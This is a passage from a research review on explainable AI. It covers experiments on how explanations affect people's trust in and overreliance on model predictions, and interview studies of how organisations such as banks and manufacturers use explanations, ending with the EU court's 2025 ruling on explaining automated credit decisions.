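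The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. Another also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with the training data, and three similar candidates from the data. The display showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions. A Black man who had passed therefore appeared as a pass, although the model would have predicted that he would fail.

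People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their overreliance was also higher, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%, and they reported more trust than the group with the least information. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody fully identified how the model worked. Listing grades, family income and class rank probably encouraged people to assume the model used them.

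Correll and colleagues designed the explanations to mislead, so the study does not show how often explanations in real products mislead people. But an honest team could easily produce a page like theirs, since accuracy figures, charts of the data and similar cases are standard features.

### Describing the training data

A contribution chart cannot show that the census data contained far fewer successful women than men. One remedy is to describe the data to users. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed a question-and-answer page for users about how the developers had collected the data, which groups the data covered, what the data were suitable for and what problems they had. The idea came from *datasheets*, which dataset creators write to document their data for developers.

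Twenty-seven people read these pages for four imagined systems. The pages for the bail and facial-expression systems had obvious warning signs, such as small samples and unequal numbers of men and women. The pages for the university admissions and speech recognition systems described fairly balanced data. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with warning signs. On a scale from 4 to 28, perceived fairness was 22.5 and 17.5, respectively. Beginners and people with machine-learning training did not differ significantly.

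The systems differed in purpose as well as data quality, and people may distrust an algorithm that recommends bail decisions more than one that recognises voices, whatever data each learned from. The study also had no group without an explanation, and it relied on ratings and interviews. The interviews are better evidence that people used the content. Twenty-two participants said that their trust depended on what the page contained, and several pointed out groups that the data under-represented. The other five trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation.

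The bar-exam study also showed people training data but left out the information that mattered. A useful description of training data has to include facts that could count against the model, such as how many women were in the data and how many of them got a loan. Even a balanced dataset does not guarantee a fair model. Three of the experts Anik and Bunt interviewed said they would also need to know which factors the system used in its decisions.

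### Text or charts

In another earlier study, *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) compared charts with words. They recruited 80 people and analysed the answers of 75. They asked participants whether an algorithm should be allowed to use certain inputs to predict either reoffending or failure to repay a loan. Half of the participants saw the data in scatterplots, and half read summaries for three subgroups.

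Overall, participants were more willing to include an input when they read about it in text, but the effect varied by input. For the loan scenario, the study's regression implies that text roughly doubled the odds of including inputs related to the loan, such as its amount, and more than halved the odds of including age. People who saw scatterplots split by outcome were the least confident, and some said they could not read them. Which inputs are fair has no correct answer, so neither format can be called more accurate. The text summaries also contained less detail than the thousands of plotted points, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from using words and how much from simplifying the data.

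*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) measured trust by asking people which of two models they would invest with. One gave men and women equal returns, while the other paid more on average but favoured one gender. In the first experiment, with 1,326 people, participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when the returns appeared in text and 34.8% of the time when they appeared in bar charts. The researchers suggest that written numbers make it easier to calculate the difference between men's and women's returns, while a tall bar draws attention to the highest profit.

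A second experiment, with 410 people and a wider range of wordings and charts, found almost no difference between text (41.0%) and bars (42.7%). It used fewer combinations of returns, which may explain why the result differed from the first experiment's. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that text makes people care more about fairness. A plain label had a clearer effect. People were less likely to choose a model labelled as biased, even when it was the fairer one, so a wrong label could do harm.

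### Choices with evidence behind them

The best-supported change is to state the size and direction of each contribution, because adding them to the same chart considerably improved comprehension in an experiment. Colour seems a good way to show them. When Kaufman and colleagues asked what had helped people understand the model, 186 participants named colour as most useful and 31 named it as least useful. Some were confused by SHAP's use of red for increases and blue for decreases. Few found the base value, the average from which a SHAP chart starts, useful, but the contributions make sense only in relation to it, so designers may do better to explain it in words than to remove it.

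Letting people change the inputs is worthwhile if they have a few extra minutes and the display is simple. Adding more kinds of chart is riskier. Xuan and colleagues showed their nine interviewees a contribution chart, a counterfactual and a set of curves together. The three could jointly answer every question in the interview, but people tended to rely on whichever they had found most intuitive. One person had wrongly ranked the inputs from the curves, saw that the contribution chart seemed to show the same ranking, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way.

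These readers had not been told what each chart could not show. Xuan and colleagues built a conversational system that tells people this when they need it. If someone looking at the curves asks which input mattered most, the system explains why the curves cannot show that, then provides a chart that can. In a test with 316 people, the system made them significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support.

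## Whether seeing a model's workings helps people catch its mistakes

Even people who know what a chart cannot show may accept a wrong prediction. To overrule a model when they should, they have to notice that it has got the case in front of them wrong. Many researchers expected simple models with visible workings to make this easier. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

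### One apartment at a time

The researchers fitted linear regression models to apartment sales on Manhattan's Upper West Side from 2013 to 2015. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. The smaller model had two inputs:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The larger model kept these numbers and added six inputs, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices.

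The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight inputs, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For all but one of the test apartments, the two-input and eight-input models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

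Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

Suppose a participant is shown a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet. If she can see the two coefficients, she adds $350,000 for the bathroom to $925,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000 to get $1,015,000. She guesses that the model will predict about $1 million, and it does. She then has to estimate the actual sale price. The apartment sold for $925,000, so she would do well to stay close to the model's prediction.

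The same formula goes badly wrong when a small apartment has several bathrooms:

| One-bedroom apartment | Bathrooms add | Floor area adds | Model's price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bathroom, 925 sq ft | $350,000 | $925,000 | $1,015,000 | $925,000 |
| 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $700,000 | $750,000 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,050,000 | $726,000 | $1,516,000 | Invented apartment |
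| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1,050,000 | $350,000 | $1,140,000 | Invented apartment |

Neither model accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The researchers put the two-bathroom apartment and the larger three-bathroom one at the end of the test to see whether people would notice. They saved the 350-square-foot apartment for a later experiment.

### Better at predicting the model, worse at correcting it

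People who could see the two-input model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow the model more closely than people using the eight-input model with its workings hidden, although doing so would have helped them. For ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but the model alone was more accurate still. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of $50,000 or more in how closely people followed the model, so it might have missed a smaller one.

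For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, people who had a model made worse estimates than people without one, and those who could see the coefficients did worst. A second experiment with 750 people used prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same.

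Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The coefficients may have distracted participants from the apartment itself. Participants may also have been influenced by *anchoring*, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. Those who could work out the formula had just entered a high guess for the model's prediction, and it was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model allowed for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower.

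In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve apartment prices before they knew there would be a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*, which is the size of the revision divided by the gap between the first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the prices of apartments the model had overpriced, possibly because they had already judged each apartment themselves without seeing a formula.

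The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. People who saw the coefficients still stayed closer to the model's inflated prices, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red notice above the two strangest apartments, telling them to consider the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the notice, people moved further from the model's price, and the difference between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't was no longer significant. Some difference may have remained for the 350-square-foot apartment (*p* = 0.10).

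The notice was always right, because the researchers had chosen the apartments themselves. A real product would need software to detect unusual inputs, and the experiment did not test how people respond when such software raises false alarms or misses a case.

A simpler explanation for why the formula did not help may be that it let people check the arithmetic, which was correct. To find the mistake, they had to ask whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is worth $350,000. The researchers had asked that question when they looked for apartments the model would overprice, and they note that a hidden model would have made the search harder. Visible workings can therefore help someone who examines the model as a whole, even if they hinder someone pricing one apartment after another.

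### What it takes to beat both the person and the model

Judged only on accuracy, pairing a person with a model is worthwhile only if the pair is more accurate than either alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) call this *complementary performance*.

Suppose an AI labels 50 reviews as positive or negative and gets 42 right. A person who corrects four of the eight mistakes gains four correct answers, but loses them all again by wrongly overruling the AI on four others. More generally, let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *k* the chance that the person keeps a right answer, and *c* the chance that the person corrects a wrong one. The pair's accuracy is *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than the AI's only if

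$$(1-a)\,c > a\,(1-k)$$

A person who corrects half of an AI's mistakes will still do worse than the AI alone if they also change too many of its right answers to wrong ones. The limit is just under one in ten right answers if the AI is right 84% of the time, but about one in 38 if it is right 95% of the time, so people have to be more selective about overriding a more accurate AI.

Bansal and colleagues looked at eight earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help, and found none in which people and the AI together did better than either alone. In one of the studies, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 51% right alone and 75% right with an AI, but the AI alone got 87% right. When the AI is more accurate than they are, people can improve by agreeing with it more often, whether or not they understand the explanation.

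To remove that shortcut, the team chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging the tone of 50 beer reviews, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

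On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words got 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them. A version that gave reasons for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low did no better.

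The averages combine two opposite effects. An argument for the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when that answer was right, but lowered it on beer reviews and logic questions when the answer was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people. A confidence figure takes less work to provide than an explanation, but for the reviews, the AI's raw confidence did not match how often it was right, and the team had to correct it first.

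### The average over hundreds of comparisons

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g*, or Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples, = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

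People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

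Neither showing the AI's explanation nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the field pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned each side its own part of the task in advance.

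The evidence for the finding about explanations is limited. It comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and it averages the effects of good and poor explanations. The researchers say they had too few studies to detect interactions, so explanations could still help under particular conditions.

The general pattern also appears with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

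This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The analysis was exploratory and tested many factors without correcting for multiple tests. The larger gains also don't show that people caught more mistakes, because people could also improve by agreeing more often with an AI that performed better than they did.

### Making people answer first, wait or ask

One remedy changes when people see the AI's advice. Doctors use *cognitive forcing functions*, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, to interrupt quick judgments. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted the idea for an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

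A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates, a mistake that people could spot by comparing the list with the photograph. Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs, in which they had to answer first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to ask for it. Results for these three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

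| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Answer first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the designs helped people when the AI was wrong but hurt them when it was right. Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. The designs are therefore worthwhile only where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

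People also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the study, those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction might pick the wrong one. A 30-second wait would also be hard to impose on a loan officer with a long queue.

People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on the full task, which included finding the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. Among other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the right ingredient.

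### Making an answer cheaper to check

Unlike forcing designs, which add effort, an explanation could remove some. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may skip both and accept the answer. The researchers think this could be why explanations failed in earlier experiments, such as those with the law school questions, where people had to follow a written argument about an already difficult text.

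Five studies with a total of 731 online workers tested the idea using mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. People could therefore check the answer by looking for a place where the path crossed a wall, without solving the maze.

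The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but did not measurably reduce it on small and medium ones. The same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because following the directions on a maze is slow. In one version the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. However, that group was very small, and the colour change made the mistake very easy to spot.

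In one study, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers from the model when they earned 50 cents for each maze they got right than when they earned 1 cent. Another study measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. They gave up more in a medium-difficulty maze than in an easy one, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Unlike most explanations, the maze explanation shows a visible fault when the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were perfect and that SHAP values do not necessarily show whether a prediction is right. The apartment formula has the same limitation. It makes the model's price easy to reproduce, but people still have to value the apartment themselves to know whether that price is right. This remedy therefore depends on finding something in each task that people can check quickly, such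 as the list of recognised ingredients beside a photograph of the meal.

### Whether computed quality scores predict human performance

Testing explanations on people is slow, so developers usually compare explanation methods by computed scores. One common score, *correctness* (also called faithfulness), estimates how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Many user studies would be unnecessary if higher scores reliably led to better human performance.

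Baer and colleagues directly varied how correct the explanations were. In their experiment with wavy lines, the highlighted area covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that determined the line's class. People then predicted the simulated AI's decisions with average accuracies of 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly higher at 100% correctness than at 70%, but the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 15 points to a slight gain.

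Less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, and nobody in the two groups with the least accurate highlights scored above 75%. Raising a method's correctness from 55% to 70% might therefore not help any users. The experiment measured how well people predicted the AI's output, and the apartment experiments show that people can get better at this without getting better at catching mistakes.

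The link looks even weaker with explanations from real models. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ mainly in what they substitute for a missing input. They scored each version in several ways. One score measured how quickly the model became uncertain as they removed the inputs the explanation ranked highest. Another measured whether a few inputs received most of the attribution, which is supposed to make an explanation easier to read.

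The researchers then had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases in an interface that stayed the same while the Shapley version changed. The 3,735 reviews covered health, credit and income data as well as real financial transactions. The computed scores poorly predicted whether people found an explanation clear or felt confident in their decision. The two studies are compatible because a badly misplaced explanation can prevent people from learning how a model works, while the differences between established methods may be too small, or of the wrong kind, to help them.

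### Crowd workers and professionals

Most of the participants in these experiments were online workers with little to lose. In the apartment experiments, they received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50. The maze study shows that people accept fewer wrong answers when they are paid for accuracy, so people may follow bad advice less often at work than in flat-fee experiments. The 2026 meta-analysis also found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, although the 2024 one found no significant difference.

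Low pay does not explain every failure. Bansal and colleagues paid for each correct answer and added a bonus that people judging reviews could not reach by copying the AI, yet explanations did not help. In the study with fraud analysts, none of the eight versions of Shapley explanations made decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations consistently made people more confident. This is the strongest sign here that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions, even when some participants are professionals. A biased model has also misled clinicians, as a later section describes, and people over-rely on chatbots too.

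It is less certain that visible coefficients would make mistakes harder to catch in other settings. The effect appeared in three of the four apartment experiments, but one team ran them all, with the same kind of model, the same neighbourhood and participants who did not value property for a living. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a red notice, and might also question a formula that adds $350,000 for each bathroom.

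## What organisations do with explanations

Researchers decided who would see an explanation in the experiments described so far, but in organisations explanations were seen mostly by the engineers who had built the model. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations about which explanation methods they used, why, and for whom. The study concentrates on local explanations because these are usually the most relevant to the people a model affects.

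### Who saw explanations in 2020

About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. They hoped such tools would help them find out why a model did badly on certain inputs and notice when incoming data no longer resembled the training data. Some also needed to get models through internal audits or answer customers' complaints.

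The other thirty or so people came from about twenty organisations. Roughly half of the organisations were businesses, and the rest were universities or other non-profits. About half of the people were researchers or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average organisation.

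Feature attribution was by far the most common method, usually in the form of Shapley values. Nobody reported using global explanations outside research. The paper lists eight examples of explanations in use, including these three:

| What the model did | Method | Who read the explanation | How the organisation judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted whether people would repay a loan | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness: whether the scores add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline |
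| Detected smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness: whether the scores reflect what drives the output |
| Checked applications for Medicare, American public health insurance | Counterfactual | Engineers | The total size of the proposed changes, after rescaling |

Engineers read the explanations in five of the eight examples. Loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators each read them in one, and the people affected by the models read them in none. The eight examples are only a selection, but Bhatt and colleagues found the same pattern across their interviews.

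All eight examples used a criterion that software can calculate, and none of the criteria measures whether a reader understood the explanation. Exact Shapley values are complete by definition, so the loan officers' explanations would pass a test of completeness even if no officer could understand them.

One firm, which the paper calls Organisation A, supplied Shapley explanations to financial institutions. Before a model went into use, risk analysts checked that it relied on the same inputs as a person would. Customer support staff could see each input's percentage share, which would let them tell someone that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The firm hoped to show customers these explanations eventually, but had not yet done so. The refused applicant from the first section had scores of 0.25 for income and 0.10 for age. She would learn that income made up 71% of the decision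 and age 29%, and that both counted in her favour, but not why the bank had refused her.

### Why explanations stayed with engineers

Organisations generally judged explanations against the views of subject experts. When an explanation disagreed with the experts, engineers found it useful as a sign that something might be wrong, but it was hard to present to a customer. Some organisations had an expert check each explanation before users saw it. Organisation A found that LIME's explanations often conflicted with people's intuition, partly because LIME relies on random samples and can give unstable results.

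However, it is risky to judge an explanation by whether an expert agrees with it. If a model relies on something it shouldn't, a correct explanation will look wrong, and an organisation that discards surprising explanations may discard the one that reveals the fault. The tests with planted errors showed that engineers don't reliably notice such faults either.

Many of the surprises came from *spurious correlations*, patterns in the data that have no causal basis. Organisation B analysed the faces of drivers on video. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, revealed that a model meant to detect raised cheeks had learned to rely on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Engineers could examine the heatmaps for one video, but had no good way to combine them across 100 million frames. To address this, the firm trained a separate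 model for each sign of drowsiness, such as closed eyes or yawning, and combined the results in a simple model.

Computing time was another obstacle. Organisation F, an insurance firm, wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced the price of their policy. The method it used estimates how much each training example affects a prediction, and it was too slow to use with customers. When the firm ran it anyway, many of the examples it found were highly unusual drivers who influenced everyone's price, so even with faster computers, customers would still see people very unlike themselves.

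Three organisations raised privacy concerns. Explanations can reveal information about the training data, and someone who collects enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model. Organisation F's explanations would also have revealed information about other customers to the customer receiving them.

Finally, many organisations had not decided what an explanation was for. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and that in some places it became a formality. Bhatt and colleagues recommend that an organisation first identify who will read the explanations, then ask what those readers need in order to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and establish how they will use the explanation.

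The paper rarely reports how many organisations gave each reason, so readers cannot rank the reasons. Most interviewees built, studied or managed models. Loan officers and customers might have given different reasons why explanations did not reach them.

### Explanation as shared work

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that much of the work of explaining a model happens between colleagues. They distinguish three roles. *Model builders* design and test the model. *Model breakers* use other kinds of knowledge to look for problems, and include subject experts, product managers and auditors. *Model consumers* use the output, and often work for the same company. One person can have more than one role.

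Work on explanations starts before the model exists. Model builders in finance asked business analysts which inputs made sense for judging credit. Some also worked with auditors on a document that explained what each input meant and why using it would not break the law. A bank's data engineer said this made it easier to gain the auditors' trust later.

Once builders had a model, they tested it on cases, often chosen with the breakers, and compared it with alternative versions. Many found it hard to explain the results because they could not tell what their colleagues didn't know. One consultant found that clients responded far better to examples and anecdotes than to mathematics.

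Once a model was in use, the data or software around it could cause a strange prediction. One interviewee said the "grueling part" was working out which side had the problem and finding the right people to fix it. A SHAP chart can be of limited help here because it shows how the model used the numbers it received, but not whether another system sent the wrong ones.

At banks, sales representatives had to give customers a reason for a refusal. They also wanted to make more loans, so they looked for explanations that would help them turn refusals into approvals. One interviewee said the representatives were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was. They could therefore use a counterfactual to help get a refused application approved, which the lender may not want. For example, if the model counts the savings in an account on the day of the application, a customer could borrow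 money from a relative for a week and get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

Explanations also affected how much colleagues trusted the builders. One data scientist gave charts to the legal and audit teams so they could defend the models to their own superiors. Over time, this earned the data science team more freedom to choose models and less monitoring. The trust may have been deserved, but an explanation that persuades an auditor to check less can do harm if the model is faulty. Another interviewee worried that people go along with a system once enough colleagues say it works, then build further systems on top of it.

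Of the 22 interviewees, 17 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the study mostly reports what people who build models said about the other roles. An earlier study, *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), draws on six months in 2017 that Passi spent working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. Whether people there trusted a model depended on more than its performance figures. Data scientists, managers and business staff also negotiated over counterintuitive results and models they could not inspect.

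### A map of research that readers took as fact

Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization*, describe a system that they built for a natural history research institution. Its departments worked together too little, and the team hoped that a map of similar research projects would suggest who could cooperate. The software made the map in four steps:

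1. It prepared the text describing each project for analysis.
2. It analysed the words, so that projects with similar descriptions got similar numerical values.
3. It sorted the projects into groups with similar values, using an algorithm called k-means.
4. It reduced the values for each project to two coordinates and drew the project as a point on the map.

Closeness on this map means roughly that two descriptions use similar language. Two teams that study the same fossils could end up far apart if one writes about climate and the other about anatomy. K-means also puts every project in exactly one group, however poorly it fits, and the software loses some information about similarity when it reduces many values to two.

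When the team presented the first version of the map, staff took it to show "things how they really are" rather than possible opportunities to cooperate. They also tended to read it as confirming what they already believed about the institution. The problem came from how staff read the map rather than from a calculation error. They gave it an authority its makers had not intended, and nothing in the map discouraged this.

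The team then held a three-hour workshop with six staff members, who worked in pairs. They received a printed version with 81 numbered projects and four transparent sheets to lay over it.

| Sheet | What it showed | How participants used it |
|---|---|---|
| Project words | The five most influential words for each project | Compared them with words they had marked in the project's description |
| Group areas | A coloured area for each group | Looked for departments and hierarchies |
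| Group words | The most influential words for each group | Checked whether a project belonged in its group |
| Uncertainty | How well each project fitted its group, in shades of grey | Discussed where the algorithm was unsure |

The words helped people finish the tasks without making them think much about the map. One participant preferred the words the pair had picked out themselves, but set this aside and completed the task. Another objected to "zoology" appearing in two groups, because it was too large a topic at the institution. Zoology was also the name of a department, but the software had treated it like any other word in the text.

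With the uncertainty sheet, by contrast, participants began to talk about the map as the product of an algorithm, and one pointed out gaps between groups where "the machine doesn't know where to go". But two of the three pairs also thought the light areas, which marked a good fit, showed the leading projects in each group. A good fit means only that a project is typical of its group, not that it is important. Benjamin and colleagues still count this as useful because it got people to question how the groups held together.

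Later in the workshop, the pairs built their own models of research at the institution from clay, string and other materials. One pair decided within ten seconds to rebuild the organisational chart. Another arranged research topics by past, present and future. The team had planned to colour the projects on the map by organisational hierarchy, but then realised this could discourage people from looking beyond that hierarchy.

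Benjamin and colleagues concluded that the system should let readers lay explanations over each other, especially the uncertainty and the groups. They also recommended showing the resources that projects use, such as the institution's collections. They did not test a redesigned system. The six workshop volunteers also had more time and encouragement to question the map than staff would have at their desks, and the study does not show whether a better-explained map would lead departments to cooperate.

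### Bank staff who explain decisions they did not make

Hong and colleagues heard about bank representatives mainly from the people who built the representatives' models. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed bank staff directly for *From Tool to Agent*, a study of 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The five in finance used automated underwriting systems, which approve or refuse loans, and then had to tell customers the decision.

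Lee and colleagues use the term *explainer-of-record* for a worker who has to answer to the customer for a decision that a system made. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described being able only to say sorry when one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other did not.

The workers wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change. One asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?" When the researchers later had finance workers design explanations, the workers designed them for the customer and included counterfactuals. An attribution chart meant for an analyst would not meet this need, because the worker has to turn it into advice during a conversation. The experiments in earlier sections tested only the person who saw the explanation. For bank staff, researchers would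 need to test what the customer understood after hearing the explanation from the worker.

Even a perfect explanation of how a bankruptcy lowered a score could leave branch managers unable to help. Two managers described bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the system had not accounted for these circumstances, but they had little opportunity to add the information or change the result.

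Some managers, including a recruiting director, could reject the AI's recommendation but had to justify doing so to their teams, whereas following it needed little explanation. If only disagreement requires a reason, people have an incentive to go along with the system even when they doubt it.

A study of five people cannot show how common these problems are in banking. The study also counted rule-based software as AI, so some of the systems may not have used machine learning. This matters little for the worker at the desk, who cannot explain even a simple rule if the bank does not disclose it.

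### The time and routines that explanations need

Staff who have access to an explanation still need time to make sense of it. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) examines this in two manufacturing companies that use sensor data to predict when equipment will fail.

Software at a German car plant warned operators about possible faults, but many of the warnings were false alarms. Each warning required an on-site inspection, so operators often collected several and decided which were urgent. When a warning proved wrong, operators and specialists might have to discuss whether to change the threshold that had triggered it.

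A pump manufacturer had a more developed routine for handling alerts from its machine-learning system, which flagged unusual sensor readings from customers' pumps. Data analysts worked out which readings had triggered the alert, and service technicians helped judge whether they meant a serious problem or something rare but normal. If the team understood the cause, it took steps to protect the customer's pump and added a rule to the company's older, rule-based software. That software could display the rule behind an alarm, so the next person to see the same problem got a readable explanation without repeating the analysis.

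Herrmann argues that this kind of explanation is teamwork, and that managers have to decide when staff may look for an explanation and how long they may spend on it. He describes four levels of effort. At the lowest, a company considers explanations hardly necessary once the AI is in place. At the second, individual professionals seek them in exceptional cases. At the third, teams and specialists work on them together. At the highest, the whole organisation uses them to justify its decisions, including to partners.

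These patterns come from interviews and group discussions, and Herrmann did not measure whether the extra time led to fewer breakdowns. The 2024 experiment with machine-learning practitioners gives some support to the idea that extra time helps, since the group that took longest also did best. But extra time is easier to justify for an expensive pump than for one loan application among hundreds. A bank might instead follow the pump maker's example by investigating unusual refusals as a team and recording what it learns for the staff who speak to customers.

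### What European law requires

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the European Union's highest court settled whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that her credit score was good. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, an earlier ruling had found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court that had to enforce that ruling did not know what Dun & Bradstreet should do in practice, so it asked the EU court.

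An explanation of an automated credit decision must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that a company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. A company that considers this information a trade secret must submit it to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

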